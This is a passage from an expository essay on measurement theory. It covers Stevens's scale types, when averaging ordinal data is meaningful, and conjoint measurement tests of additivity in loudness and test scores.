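Finite data may show no violation of any axiom and still fit no additive measure. Suppose we make three comparisons among six rods and find that *a* ∘ *b* ≻ *c* ∘ *d*, that *c* ∘ *e* ≻ *a* ∘ *f* and that *d* ∘ *f* ≻ *b* ∘ *e*. No two of these results conflict. But each rod appears once on the longer side and once on the shorter side, so adding the three results would make the total length of the six rods greater than itself. The only way to be sure that finite data fit an additive measure is to write each comparison as an inequality and check whether some set of numbers satisfies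 them all. Suppes and Zinnes cite a proof that, for finite difference structures, no simple finite list of axioms could replace this check.

Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, accept that an empirical structure drastically simplifies an experiment, leaving out the lighting, the noise in the corridor and everything else a careful experimenter has to control. Philosophers influenced by metrology, such as Eran Tal, have complained that the representational theory neglects accuracy, uncertainty and calibration, which make up most of the work of measurement.

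Baccelli (2018), in *Beyond the Metrological Viewpoint*, replies that the theory is about measurability and was never meant to describe measuring. His best evidence is a theorem by Alper and Narens about attributes whose degrees form a continuum. If the symmetries of such an attribute meet two conditions, there are only three possibilities: we are free to choose the unit, both the unit and the zero, or the zero and a unit from a restricted range, such as the units we get by repeatedly doubling or halving a given one. No known measuring procedure has the third kind of freedom, so the theorem cannot be describing such a procedure.

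The example shows that some of the theory has nothing to do with procedures. Baccelli's view is less convincing as a reading of what the founders intended, since he quotes them as writing that constructing the mapping "is precisely the measurement procedure". His distinction is still useful, because a good that is hard to measure may be measurable in principle.

### Are the numbers already there?

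Michell (2020), in *Representational measurement theory*, argues that the theory refutes itself. He traces it to nineteenth-century mathematicians who wanted their subject to be independent of its applications, and so had to explain how numbers get attached to a world that does not contain them. But a homomorphism, he argues, can exist only if the empirical structure already has the mathematical structure that the numbers represent. Michell also holds that we measure attributes, not objects, and that the ratios between lengths are the positive real numbers. On this view, scientists discover or estimate numbers rather than assign them.

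Michell's premise about structure is correct, and the theory's defenders can accept it. A representation theorem shows that numbers can represent an attribute's relations if those relations satisfy the axioms. It cannot create additive structure in an attribute that lacks it. Michell's step from this structure to the presence of numbers in the world is more contentious, because it depends on the view that a real number just is a ratio of magnitudes. Someone who thinks that numbers are abstract objects, or a useful notation, could accept everything he says about the structure of length and reject this step. Michell also needs to say which additive relation fixes the ratio, since combining lengths end to end gives a different ratio from combining them at right angles. He could reply that the first ratio belongs to length and the second to area.

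This dispute makes little difference to whether happiness is quantitative. Michell and the representational theorists disagree about what numbers are, but both hold that happiness would need additive structure before its scores could express amounts. In practice, they differ over what counts as evidence. A theory restricted to observable relations between objects would have trouble with an attribute like temperature, for which the evidence is indirect.

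Rizza denies that the theory has this restriction. He agrees with Tal that physicists do not usually start with raw comparisons and then assign numbers, but he regards the theorems as mathematical tools for particular problems, not as a doctrine about how all measurement must proceed. The philosopher J. E. Wolff similarly argues that the theory provides semantic foundations, which concern what measurements mean.

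Rizza thinks such tools are especially useful in the social sciences, where it is easy to do arithmetic that corresponds to nothing. For example, the product of two negative numbers is positive, but multiplying two debts does not produce a credit. Averaging purely ordinal data is the same kind of mistake. The remedy is to state in non-numerical terms what the numbers are supposed to represent.

The data may still be numerical. Rizza describes a model from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, in which people give numbers to sounds. If the pattern of their answers satisfies certain conditions, researchers can use it to define a comparison of the gaps between sounds, then construct a scale from that comparison. Answers to happiness questions could in principle provide evidence of additive structure in the same way, but the evidence would come from the pattern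 of the answers, not from the fact that they are numbers.

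## Stevens's scale types and the statistics they allow

Psychologists collected numerical judgements of sensations long before theorists had axioms for them. A dispute over one set of these judgements led to the classification of scales that most researchers now learn.

### The dispute over loudness

In 1932, the British Association for the Advancement of Science asked a committee of physicists and psychologists whether human sensation could be measured. The committee, which became known as the Ferguson Committee, debated the question for seven years. In its interim report of 1938, one member complained that his colleagues "came out by that same door as they went in". The final report, in 1940, concentrated on one example, the *sone scale* of loudness, which the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had published with H. Davis in 1938.

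Stevens had asked listeners to judge the ratio between the loudness of two tones, and he assigned numbers to match, so a tone judged twice as loud as another got twice as many sones. The 19 members of the committee could not agree on whether this was measurement. One held that any quantitative law relating a sensation to its stimulus is "not merely false but is in fact meaningless" until somebody explains what it means to add sensations.

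Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that the committee was arguing about the meaning of the word "measurement". He defined it as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules", paraphrasing Norman Campbell, who had sat on the committee. Different rules produce different kinds of scale, so the useful question is which kind a given scale is. He thought physicists had overemphasized physical addition. He claimed that a laboratory with three suitable balances could make a full set of standard weights without ever putting two weights in the same pan.

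Under this definition the sone scale is a case of measurement, because Stevens had a rule for turning judgements into numerals. But the definition does not settle whether loudness has ratios for listeners to judge, which the sceptics on the committee doubted. Michell later charged that the definition hides this question. If listeners do perceive ratios, their judgements should be consistent. For example, if they judge one tone half as loud as a second, and the second half as loud as a third, they should judge the first a quarter as loud as the third. Stevens's paper reports no check of this kind.

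### The four types

Stevens classified scales by their admissible transformations, the changes we can make to the numbers without losing the information they carry. Each successive type also requires observers to make one more kind of comparison. For a nominal scale, they only have to tell whether two things belong to the same class. For an ordinal scale, they must also tell which of two things is greater, for an interval scale whether two differences are equal, and for a ratio scale whether two ratios are equal.

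| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Examples | Statistics Stevens adds at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | *x*′ = *f*(*x*), where *f* never gives two classes the same number | Numbers on football shirts | Number of cases, mode |
| Ordinal | *x*′ = *f*(*x*), where *f* is any increasing function | Mineral hardness, grades of leather | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | *x*′ = α*x* + β, with α > 0 | Celsius temperature, calendar dates | Mean, standard deviation, product-moment correlation |
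| Ratio | *x*′ = α*x*, with α > 0 | Length, duration | Coefficient of variation |

Stevens allowed a statistic on a scale if its result still holds after any of the scale's admissible transformations. The person at the median of a group stays there under any relabelling that preserves the order, so the median is allowed on ordinal scales. The list of statistics is cumulative, so the median is also allowed on every scale above ordinal. An order-preserving relabelling can change which item is at the mean, but a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit cannot. If three days have temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 °C, the second day is at the mean, and it is still at the mean when the figures become 50, 68 and 86 °F.

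Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the three days, it is about 41% in Celsius and 22% in Fahrenheit, because moving the zero changes the mean without changing the spread. For lengths, it is the same in inches and centimetres.

Stevens added two further types in 1959, which *Measurement in Science* describes. On a *log-interval* scale, we can replace each number *x* with α*x*^β, for any positive α and β. Suppose we could find out only which ratios between the lengths of some rods were equal. Rods of 2, 4 and 8 cm have equal ratios between neighbours, and so do the squares 4, 16 and 64, so we could record what we knew with either set of numbers. Taking logarithms turns a log-interval scale into an interval scale.

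On an *absolute* scale, we cannot change the numbers at all. Counts and probabilities are the usual examples. The chance that two fair coins both land heads is ½ × ½ = ¼. If we doubled every probability, as we can double every length by halving the unit, this equation would become 1 × 1 = ½, which is false.

### Why so few types occur

The theorem by Alper and Narens that Baccelli used as evidence helps explain why scientists use so few types of scale. *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement* (Hand, 1996) describes the two numbers theorists now use to classify scales. The *degree of homogeneity* is how many objects we can give any numbers we like, provided we keep them in order. The *degree of uniqueness* is how many numbers we must fix before all the others are fixed too.

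On a ratio scale, both degrees are 1. We can give one rod any positive number, and that number determines the numbers of all the other rods. On an interval scale, both are 2, because we can choose the numbers for any two temperatures, and those determine the rest. On an ordinal scale, both are infinite. We can give any finite set of minerals any increasing numbers and still change the numbers of the minerals in between.

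The theorem concerns attributes whose degrees form a continuum. If the degree of homogeneity is at least 1 and the degree of uniqueness is finite, then the degree of uniqueness is at most 2. No such scale lets us choose exactly three numbers, or exactly ten. This leaves ratio scales, interval scales and a type between them that no known measuring procedure uses. Ordinal scales are outside the theorem because their degree of uniqueness is infinite, and absolute scales are outside it because we cannot change even one of their numbers. The theorem limits the possible types, but it does not show which of them, if any, applies to friendship or pain.

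### How relabelling can reverse an average

Researchers routinely average answers that Stevens would call ordinal. Suppose people rate how close they are to their best friend from 1 to 5. The three people in group A answer 1, 3 and 5, and the three in group B answer 2, 2 and 4. Group A has the higher mean, 3 against about 2.67. If the answers are only ordinal, we may replace the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with 1, 4, 4.2, 4.8 and 5, which are in the same order. Group B then has the higher mean, about 4.27 against 3.4.

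| Labels | Group A | Group B | Mean of A | Mean of B | Median of A | Median of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 2, 4 | 3 | 2.67 | 3 | 2 |
| New | 1, 4.2, 5 | 4, 4, 4.8 | 3.4 | 4.27 | 4.2 | 4 |

Group A has the higher mean with the original labels, but group B does with the new ones. The new labels make the step from 1 to 2 much larger than the others, which greatly lowers group A's mean relative to group B's, because group A has the only person at 1.

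Group A keeps the higher median because its middle person has a closer friendship than the middle person in group B, under any numbering that preserves the order. This claim is narrower than saying that friendships in group A are closer on average. Comparing medians can still depend on the numbering when a group has an even number of people, because the usual method averages the two middle values, and that average depends on the sizes of the steps between levels. Two people at 1 and 5 have a median of 3, which is higher than the median of two people who are both at 2. With the new labels, the first pair still has a median of 3, but the second pair has a median of 4.

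Hand, following earlier theorists, calls a statement *empirically meaningful* for a scale if no admissible transformation changes whether the statement is true. By this definition, "group A has the higher mean" is meaningful on an interval scale but generally not on an ordinal one.

Hand shows why it matters that the definition applies to statements rather than statistics. Stevens permits means on interval scales, but some statements about means are not meaningful on those scales. If three cities have average temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 °C, the first two averages add up to the third. In Fahrenheit the averages are 50, 68 and 86, and they do not. Some statements are not meaningful even on ratio scales. If three average lengths are 2, 3 and 6 metres, the first two numbers multiply to give the third, but in centimetres the numbers are 200, 300 and 600, and they do not. A list of permitted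 statistics for each scale type is therefore at best a rough guide.

People may call a comparison of means "meaningless" either because closeness itself is only ordinal or because the answers reveal only its order. Michell prefers to say that a conclusion about means does not *follow* from ordinal data, which is true in both cases. This wording seems better, since the relabelling shows only that the conclusion does not follow from the data.

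### The football numbers

Lord attacked Stevens's restrictions with a comic story in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). A professor teaches his students that it is wrong to average test scores, but he does it himself behind a locked door. He feels so guilty that he has a nervous breakdown and retires. The university then lets him run a vending machine that sells cloth numbers for football shirts. The first-year players complain that the 1,600 numbers their team bought are too low and that the second-year team is laughing at them.

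The professor consults a statistician, who finds that the machine's original numbers have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16, while the first-years' numbers have a mean of 50.3. The means of random samples of 1,600 would have a standard deviation of 16/√1600, or 0.4, so the first-years' mean is ten standard deviations below the original mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, the probability of a deviation this large is less than 1/10², or 1%. Somebody has probably tampered with the machine. When the professor protests that nobody can add football numbers, the statistician replies that "the numbers don't remember where they came from".

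Lord had a serious purpose. In a memorandum the previous year, *On the Statistical Treatment of Test Scores*, Lord (1952) described his aim as an "earnest attempt" to dispel a "libel" on test scores and the statistics people calculate from them.

Lord's statistician is right about the machine, but Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) point out in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* that his conclusion is not about the players. The numbers are nominal as labels for players, whereas the test concerns how the machine issued them. Zand Scholten and Borsboom also argue that the numbers measure the machine's bias on an interval scale, so the test obeys Stevens's rule after all.

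The case against Lord holds without this further step. Suppose we gave every number in the machine and in the sample a new label, chosen at random. This would not change whether the first-years received a random sample, so the statistician's conclusion is meaningful even on a nominal scale. It would only affect whether a comparison of means could detect the tampering. Zand Scholten and Borsboom note that this test would miss some tampering even without relabelling, such as removing all the numbers from 1 to 30 and from 70 to 99.

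We can therefore learn something about the machine by averaging the numbers, but the averages would not support the claim that second-year players have more of some attribute than first-years. A school that averages test scores may learn that one class's scores are too high to be due to chance. Whether the pupils in that class have more ability on average also depends on how much ability separates each score from the next.

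### Does scale type depend on the question?

Many statisticians sided with Lord. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) objected to textbooks and computer programs that choose a statistical test based on scale type. They argued that scale type depends partly on what the researcher wants to know and is not a property of the data.

Their best example is a party raffle in which guests received numbered tickets in order of arrival. The winning ticket was 126. One guest checked whether it matched her own, which treats the number as a label. She then remarked that there did not seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats it as a count. A man with ticket 56 realised that he had arrived too early to win, which uses only the order. If he had known how regularly people arrived, he could have used the difference of 70 to estimate how much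 later he should have arrived.

Hand prefers to say that the structure of what we are measuring fixes the scale type. We can use less of that structure. Comparing two sticks to see which is longer uses only the order of their lengths, but the comparison does not make length an ordinal attribute.

The raffle is compatible with Hand's view. The ticket number was evidence about several attributes, including arrival order, arrival time and the number of guests, each with its own structure. The guests chose which attribute to ask about, but not its structure. Similarly, a psychologist can treat friendship ratings as an interval scale and calculate their mean, but this does not give friendship steps of equal size.

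Stipulating a scale can still be useful. Hand imagines choosing ten rocks, numbering them from 1 to 10 in order of hardness, and giving every new rock the number of the softest of the ten that is harder than it. Other researchers could use the same ten rocks to reproduce the average for a pile of stones, and perhaps predict the average for the next pile. The *operational* view of measurement identifies an attribute with the procedure for measuring it, so on this view no further question about hardness remains. But anyone who thinks hardness is a feature of rocks, and not just a score, will want to know whether the average reveals anything about hardness beyond how the rocks are ordered.

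According to Hand, much of the controversy comes from confusing what we need to calculate a statistic with what we need to interpret it. We can calculate a mean from any list of numbers, but to interpret it as a claim about an attribute, we have to know how the numbers relate to that attribute.

This can be a problem even when the numbers come from a ratio scale. Hand discusses using the amount of food an animal eats to measure its hunger. Grams of food have ratios, but nothing shows that an animal that eats twice as much is twice as hungry. The logarithm of the amount would measure hunger just as well, so grams of food are at best an ordinal scale of hunger.

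He also discusses speed and duration. Suppose two groups of two people make a 60-mile journey. In the first group, one person travels at 15 miles per hour and the other at 60. In the second, both travel at 30. The first group has the higher average speed, at 37.5 miles per hour, but it also takes longer on average, at 2.5 hours against 2. Both statements are true, because speed and duration are different attributes. But suppose a psychologist uses task performance to measure some underlying ability, and has no reason to prefer speed to duration. Each measure then only ranks people by ability, and which group has the higher average ability depends on which measure is used.

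Velleman and Wilkinson are more convincing when they say that researchers should be free to look for patterns in data before they settle on a scale type. Hand agrees that any analysis is acceptable at that stage. Velleman and Wilkinson accept that a researcher who has reached a conclusion should then check whether the data could plausibly have the scale type it requires. They therefore disagree with Hand more about when to consider scale type than about which conclusions are sound.

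### Knowing something about the steps

Velleman and Wilkinson also repeat a complaint by the statistician John Tukey. If a measuring instrument is slightly miscalibrated, equal steps in its readings will not correspond to exactly equal steps in the attribute. Under Stevens's scheme, the readings would then count as only ordinal, and nearly all the information about their sizes would be lost. Stevens was less strict than many of his followers. He admitted that most psychological scales were ordinal and that averaging them often led to "fruitful results", but he warned that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal.

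In *On Measurement Scales* (2021), Larroulet Philippi proposed drawing the line between ordinal and interval scales according to what researchers believe about a scale's steps. In *Against Prohibition* (2022), he worked out when such beliefs justify comparing the averages of two groups.

Some comparisons of averages require no assumptions about the sizes of the steps between answers. In American data that the economist Richard Easterlin published in 1974, 4% of the richest group said they were "not very happy", against 13% of the poorest. In the richest group, 41% were "fairly happy" or less, against 68% of the poorest. The richest group has a smaller share at or below each level, so its average is higher whatever numbers are assigned to the answers, as long as happier answers get higher numbers.

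Other comparisons depend on a few particular steps. Suppose four minerals in set A have Mohs numbers 1, 2, 3 and 8, and four in set B have 2, 2, 3 and 3. Both sets contain a 2 and a 3, which cancel out, leaving 1 and 8 against 2 and 3. Set A is therefore harder on average exactly when the step from 1 to 2 is smaller than the distance from 3 to 8. A researcher can be confident that it is smaller without believing that all the steps are equal.

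She does not need to be certain either. Let *H* be the hypothesis that set A is harder on average, and *K* the condition that the step from 1 to 2 is smaller than the distance from 3 to 8. The Mohs numbers, *E*, show that *H* is true if and only if *K* is. If *H* and *K* were independent before she saw the numbers, Bayes' theorem gives

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H*)P(*K*) / [P(*H*)P(*K*) + P(not-*H*)P(not-*K*)].

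If she initially gives *H* a probability of 0.5 and *K* a probability of 0.9, the probability of *H* rises to 0.9. The data support *H* whenever she thinks *K* more likely than not.

Larroulet Philippi shows that a defender of the general ban on averages cannot coherently require researchers to always give *K* a probability of exactly 0.5 so that ordinal data never support either side. If we replace the mineral at 8 with one at 7, the relevant distance runs from 3 to 7 instead of from 3 to 8. This distance is shorter, so the researcher has to be less confident that it exceeds the step from 1 to 2, and she cannot give both conditions a probability of 0.5.

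Beliefs about the sizes of the steps can have several sources. For example, we may already know that people living in secure peace are happier on average than people struggling to survive a civil war. If their survey answers don't settle which group is happier, we can use that knowledge to infer something about the sizes of the steps.

Friedrich Mohs chose the ten minerals in his scale so that the steps between them would not be too uneven, although methodologists usually present the scale as the model of a pure ranking. His evidence came partly from drawing a file across specimens to judge how much they resisted and how much noise they made. The physicist David Tabor later summarised tests that pressed a point into each mineral. Each step was about 60% larger than the one before, except for the step from 9 to 10, which was much larger still. At that rate, the distance from 3 to 8 is about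 forty times the step from 1 to 2, so set A is clearly harder on average.

Larroulet Philippi concedes that if researchers know only the order of a scale's steps, they cannot compare averages unless one group does at least as well at every cut. His argument is convincing against a general ban, but it assumes that the steps have sizes. The condition *K* compares two such sizes, so if hardness is merely ordinal, *K* is neither true nor false, and it makes no sense to give it a probability of 0.9. Tabor's figures do not remove this doubt, because they come from pressing a point into the minerals, which raises the same question as Rockwell hardness does.

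## Testing for quantity where degrees cannot be physically added

Nobody can test whether hardness, pain or ability has additive structure by laying two degrees of it end to end. *Conjoint measurement* can test for this structure indirectly when two factors jointly determine how much of an attribute something has and observers can rank the results. Under certain conditions, the ranking alone shows that both factors and the outcome are quantitative.

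The economist Gérard Debreu published a version of the theory in 1960, and Duncan Luce and John Tukey published a more general one in 1964. Luce and Suppes consider Archimedes a partial forerunner, since his axioms for an unequal balance involve both an object's weight and its distance from the pivot. They agree with critics in the 1940s that the classical models of measurement mostly did not suit psychology, but think the critics were wrong to conclude that sound psychological measurement was impossible.

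### Trading one factor against another

Suppose a listener wears headphones that play a tone to each ear, and we can set the two intensities separately. For any two combinations of left and right intensity, she can tell us which sounds louder overall. We do not assume that loudness comes in amounts.

If intensity *b* in her left ear with *x* in her right sounds exactly as loud as *a* in her left with *y* in her right, then the step from *a* to *b* on the left changes loudness as much as the step from *x* to *y* on the right. If a further step on the left, from *b* to *c*, also matches the step from *x* to *y*, the two steps on the left have equal effects on loudness. We have compared these two steps without adding anything, by matching each to the same step on the right. Repeating this gives a standard sequence, like the rows of copied rods.

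This works only if the choice of yardstick makes no difference. If two steps on the left matched the same step on the right, but matched different steps when we used louder tones on the right, there would be no answer to whether the two steps on the left were equal. The conditions of conjoint measurement rule this out.

### The conditions

Write (*a*, *x*) for the combination of level *a* of one factor with level *x* of the other, and ≿ for "at least as great as". We assume that the combinations form a complete order, with ties allowed, and that each factor makes some difference. There are four further conditions:

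- *Independence*, or single cancellation: if (*a*, *x*) ≿ (*b*, *x*) for one level *x*, then (*a*, *w*) ≿ (*b*, *w*) for every level *w*, and likewise with the factors exchanged. If a left-ear tone is the louder of two with silence on the right, it must also be the louder with a loud tone there.
- *Double cancellation*: if (*b*, *x*) ≿ (*a*, *y*) and (*c*, *y*) ≿ (*b*, *z*), then (*c*, *x*) ≿ (*a*, *z*).
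- *Solvability*: for any *a*, *b* and *x*, there is a level *y* such that (*b*, *y*) ∼ (*a*, *x*), and likewise for the other factor. Some change in one factor always exactly offsets a change in the other.
- *The Archimedean condition*: a series of equal steps in either factor, however small, eventually passes any given level.

Luce and Tukey proved that if these conditions hold, we can assign a number *f*(*a*) to each level of the first factor and *g*(*x*) to each level of the second so that

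(*a*, *x*) ≿ (*b*, *y*) exactly when *f*(*a*) + *g*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*b*) + *g*(*y*).

We are free to choose a zero for each factor and one unit for both, so the numbers form interval scales.

Double cancellation looks arbitrary, but it follows from addition. If the effects of the two factors add, its two premises mean that

*f*(*b*) + *g*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*a*) + *g*(*y*)

*f*(*c*) + *g*(*y*) ≥ *f*(*b*) + *g*(*z*).

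Adding the two inequalities puts *f*(*b*) and *g*(*y*) on both sides. Cancelling them leaves *f*(*c*) + *g*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*a*) + *g*(*z*), which is the conclusion. An ordering that breaks the condition therefore cannot come from adding the effects of the two factors, whatever numbers we assign to those effects.

### Two tables of ranks

Suppose two listeners each rank nine combinations of left-ear and right-ear sound intensities from 1, the quietest, to 9, the loudest. The rows are the three left-ear intensities and the columns are the three right-ear intensities.

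| First listener | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| *b* | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| *c* | 6 | 8 | 9 |

| Second listener | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| *b* | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| *c* | 5 | 8 | 9 |

In both tables the ranks increase along every row and down every column, so both satisfy independence. The tables differ only in that 5 and 6 are swapped.

In both tables, (*b*, *x*) outranks (*a*, *y*), by 3 to 2, and (*c*, *y*) outranks (*b*, *z*), by 8 to 7. Double cancellation then requires (*c*, *x*) to outrank (*a*, *z*). It does for the first listener, by 6 to 5, but not for the second, where (*c*, *x*) has rank 5 and (*a*, *z*) has rank 6. The second table therefore cannot result from adding a left-ear effect to a right-ear effect.

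Adding row and column contributions can produce the first table. If the rows contribute 0, 6 and 15 and the columns contribute 0, 4 and 12, the totals are 0, 4 and 12 in the first row, 6, 10 and 18 in the second, and 15, 19 and 27 in the third. Ranking these totals gives the table exactly.

If the effects do add, the first listener's ranks also show that the step from *b* to *c* on the left is larger than the step from *a* to *b*. Since (*c*, *y*) outranks (*b*, *z*), the step from *b* to *c* is larger than the step from *y* to *z* on the right. Since (*a*, *z*) outranks (*b*, *y*), by 5 to 4, the step from *y* to *z* is larger than the step from *a* to *b*. If the listener had ranked only the three left-ear tones, we could have given them numbers that fit the ranking and made either step the larger.

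The nine ranks do not determine how much larger the second step is than the first. With row values of 0, 6 and 15, the second step is one and a half times the first. But row values of 0, 3 and 22 with column values of 0, 2 and 20 produce the same ranks, and they make the second step more than six times the first. Researchers would need more intensities, or exact matches between combinations, to narrow the range of possible ratios.

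Even a complete set of comparisons doesn't determine whether to represent two factors as adding or as multiplying. Narens and Luce give momentum, which depends on mass and velocity, as an example of a conjoint structure. Momentum is mass times velocity, but the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so we can also represent the ordering of momenta by a sum, and it satisfies every cancellation condition.

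The choice matters because, like other relabellings, it can reverse a comparison of averages. Physicists have independent reasons to prefer the usual scale of momentum to its logarithm. For example, total momentum stays the same when balls collide. Even if loudness passed every test, psychologists would still need a reason to treat equal steps as equal differences rather than equal ratios.

### What a finite table can test

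No experiment can refute solvability or the Archimedean condition directly. If we fail to find a right-ear tone that exactly offsets a change on the left, a finer dial might find one. If a hundred equal steps do not reach some level, a thousand might. As with the rods, additive numbers can exist even where solvability fails. For example, the first listener's table has no ties, but additive numbers fit it.

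Independence and double cancellation can both be tested, but a small table tests double cancellation only weakly. There are 42 ways to rank the cells of a three-by-three table so that the ranks increase along every row and down every column, and only six of them violate double cancellation. A listener whose answers satisfied independence but were otherwise random, with all 42 rankings equally likely, would pass six times out of seven. A larger table gives a stricter test because it contains more three-by-three tables to check. There are 16 in a four-by-four table and 100 in a five-by-five table.

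A larger table can pass all these checks and still fit no additive numbers. The logician Dana Scott showed in 1964 that ruling this out takes a series of further cancellation conditions, each involving more comparisons. One form of *triple cancellation* is that if (*b*, *w*) ≿ (*a*, *x*), (*a*, *z*) ≿ (*b*, *y*) and (*d*, *y*) ≿ (*c*, *z*), then (*d*, *w*) ≿ (*c*, *x*). In terms of steps, if the step from *a* to *b* is at least as large as the step from *w* to *x*, *y* to *z* at least as large as *a* to *b*, and *c* to *d* at least as large as *y* to *z*, then *c* to *d* must be at least as large as *w* to *x*.

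The comparisons of the six rods broke the general rule. If every level of each factor appears equally often on both sides of a list of comparisons, the combinations on one side cannot all be greater than the ones they are compared with. Scott proved that additive numbers can be found for any finite table that never breaks this rule. Luce and Tukey could stop at double cancellation because their other conditions, including solvability and the Archimedean condition, guarantee the rest of the rule.

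Some versions of these conditions are not useful tests. In 2007, while studying whether attitudes are quantitative, Andrew Kyngdon and Ben Richards found that some versions of triple cancellation contradict independence, and that many others hold automatically whenever double cancellation does. Counting the automatic ones as successes would exaggerate the evidence.

### What a failed test shows

A violation of double cancellation does not prove that the outcome lacks additive structure, because the factors may combine in some other way. For example, the surface area of a closed cylinder with radius *r* and height *h* is 2π times *r*(*r* + *h*). All three attributes are quantities, and increasing either the radius or the height increases the area, so independence holds. The table gives *r*(*r* + *h*) for three radii and three heights.

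| | Height 1 | Height 5 | Height 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 1 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| Radius 2 | 6 | 14 | 24 |
| Radius 3 | 12 | 24 | 39 |

A cylinder of radius 2 and height 1 has the same total surface area as one of radius 1 and height 5. A cylinder of radius 3 and height 5 has the same area as one of radius 2 and height 10. Double cancellation then requires a cylinder of radius 3 and height 1 to have the same area as one of radius 1 and height 10, but their areas are 24π and 22π. The condition fails because extra height adds more area to a wide cylinder than to a narrow one, and no change of scale removes this interaction.

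A test of double cancellation therefore tests the joint hypothesis that the attribute is quantitative and that these two factors contribute to it separately. Many factors that affect human goods probably interact. For instance, money may do more for someone's happiness if she has time to spend it. If the ranking of combinations of money and free time violated double cancellation, this interaction might be the reason, and happiness could still be a quantity.

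### Loudness in two ears

Experimenters have repeatedly used the headphone arrangement because they can set the intensity in each ear exactly and need only ask listeners which combination is louder. In 1972, Willem Levelt and two colleagues reported that listeners' comparisons fitted an additive rule, but in 1983 Gerd Gigerenzer and Gerhard Strube reported systematic violations of additivity. In 2005, Ragnar Steingrimsson and Luce tested a version of double cancellation that uses exact matches instead of inequalities, and found that it mostly held.

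These results are some evidence that loudness is quantitative, but they do not settle the matter. The violations, if they are real, have at least two possible explanations: loudness may lack additive structure, or a loud tone in one ear may partly mask a soft one in the other, so that the ears do not contribute separately. Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by using sounds that are less likely to mask each other. If additivity then held, this would suggest that the violations came from the interaction between the ears.

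### Ability and test answers

In education, the two factors are usually a person's ability and the easiness of a question, and the outcome is the probability of a correct answer. Judging teachers by their pupils' progress usually assumes that a gain of ten points represents the same amount of learning wherever a pupil starts. Scale designers claim that their scales have this property, but Ballou (2012), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, points out that the claim requires pupils and questions to form a conjoint additive structure, which is difficult to confirm.

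Researchers cannot set a person's ability as they can set a tone, so they group people by total score and find the proportion of each group that answers each question correctly. Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979), in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, did this with data on 490 people from a nine-item checklist for predicting whether parolees would break the terms of their parole. The documentation for Domingue's *ConjointChecks* (2024), a free program for testing cancellation conditions, reproduces the table of proportions.

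Two of the nine items show a clear problem.

| Total score | People | Scored a point on item 4 | Scored a point on item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61 | 39% | 18% |
| 6 | 86 | 58% | 95% |

Item 4 is easier to score on than item 5 for people with a total of 3, but much harder for people with a total of 6. Independence requires the same item to be easier in both groups. The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, since the counts are 24 people against 11 in the first group and 50 against 82 in the second. These two items have no single order of easiness, so the table cannot provide evidence of amounts.

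Perline, Wright and Wainer concluded that the parole data did not satisfy the axioms. The program's documentation gives a violation rate of about 9% for these data, compared with about 4% for a set of test results that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. Neither percentage means much on its own, because a few lucky guesses by pupils could put two proportions in the wrong order even if the underlying probabilities satisfied every condition.

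*Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* (Student and Read, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from a 20-question test.

| Total score | Question X | Question Y | Question Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 14 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

On question Y, the group that scored 9 did slightly better than the group that scored 14 (0.72 against 0.69). This violates independence if we take the figures as exact, but sampling error could easily account for it. Student and Read also mistakenly say that double cancellation fails because 0.70 should exceed 0.72. Given their two premises, that 0.61 exceeds 0.36 and 0.76 exceeds 0.69, the condition implies only that 0.70 exceeds 0.45, which it does.

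### Allowing for noise

George Karabatsos developed a Bayesian method in 2001 that allows for sampling error. It assumes that the true proportions obey the cancellation conditions, expresses uncertainty about them as probabilities, and updates those probabilities with the data. This gives a range of plausible values for each cell of the table, and an observed proportion outside its range counts as a violation.

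Karabatsos (2004) later proposed a general way to test exact axioms on noisy data without first rewriting them as claims about probabilities, and applied it to 16 axioms, including double cancellation. Most tests stopped at double cancellation, so *On Bayesian Testing of Additive Conjoint Measurement Axioms Using Synthetic Likelihood* (Karabatsos, 2017) introduced a single test of the whole series of conditions.

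Domingue (2012), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, improved Karabatsos's 2001 method. His program draws thousands of three-by-three tables at random from the full table and finds the share of checks that fail. He showed that the program could distinguish simulated data that met the conditions from data that did not. An existing test scale that had seemed to satisfy the conditions under the original method failed under his.

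Domingue (2014) applied the method to a reading assessment that its designers had intended to have equal intervals. Student and Read report that violations were more than twice as frequent as in comparable data simulated from the Rasch model, a statistical model in which ability and easiness combine additively. Despite its careful design, the test did not have an additive structure.

That result does not show that reading ability is merely ordinal. The questions may have drawn on several abilities, such as vocabulary and background knowledge, so a question that was easy for one group could be hard for another. Nor does the result show that conclusions from the scores are badly wrong. In his dissertation, Domingue simulated fitting the Rasch model to data that do not match it. The resulting scale placed people of low ability too close together, but comparisons between schools and estimates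 of how well educational programmes work changed little.

Sample size matters a great deal. Domingue's simulations used 15,000 people, far more than most psychological studies. Student and Read tested his method with 250 and 1,000 people. They simulated additive data from the Rasch model and compared them with data in which questions varied widely in how sharply they separated people of higher and lower ability. With such variation, which questions are easier depends on a person's ability, as it did for the two parole items. The average violation rates for tests with questions of similar difficulty were as follows.

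| People | Questions | Additive data | Non-additive data |
|---|---|---|---|
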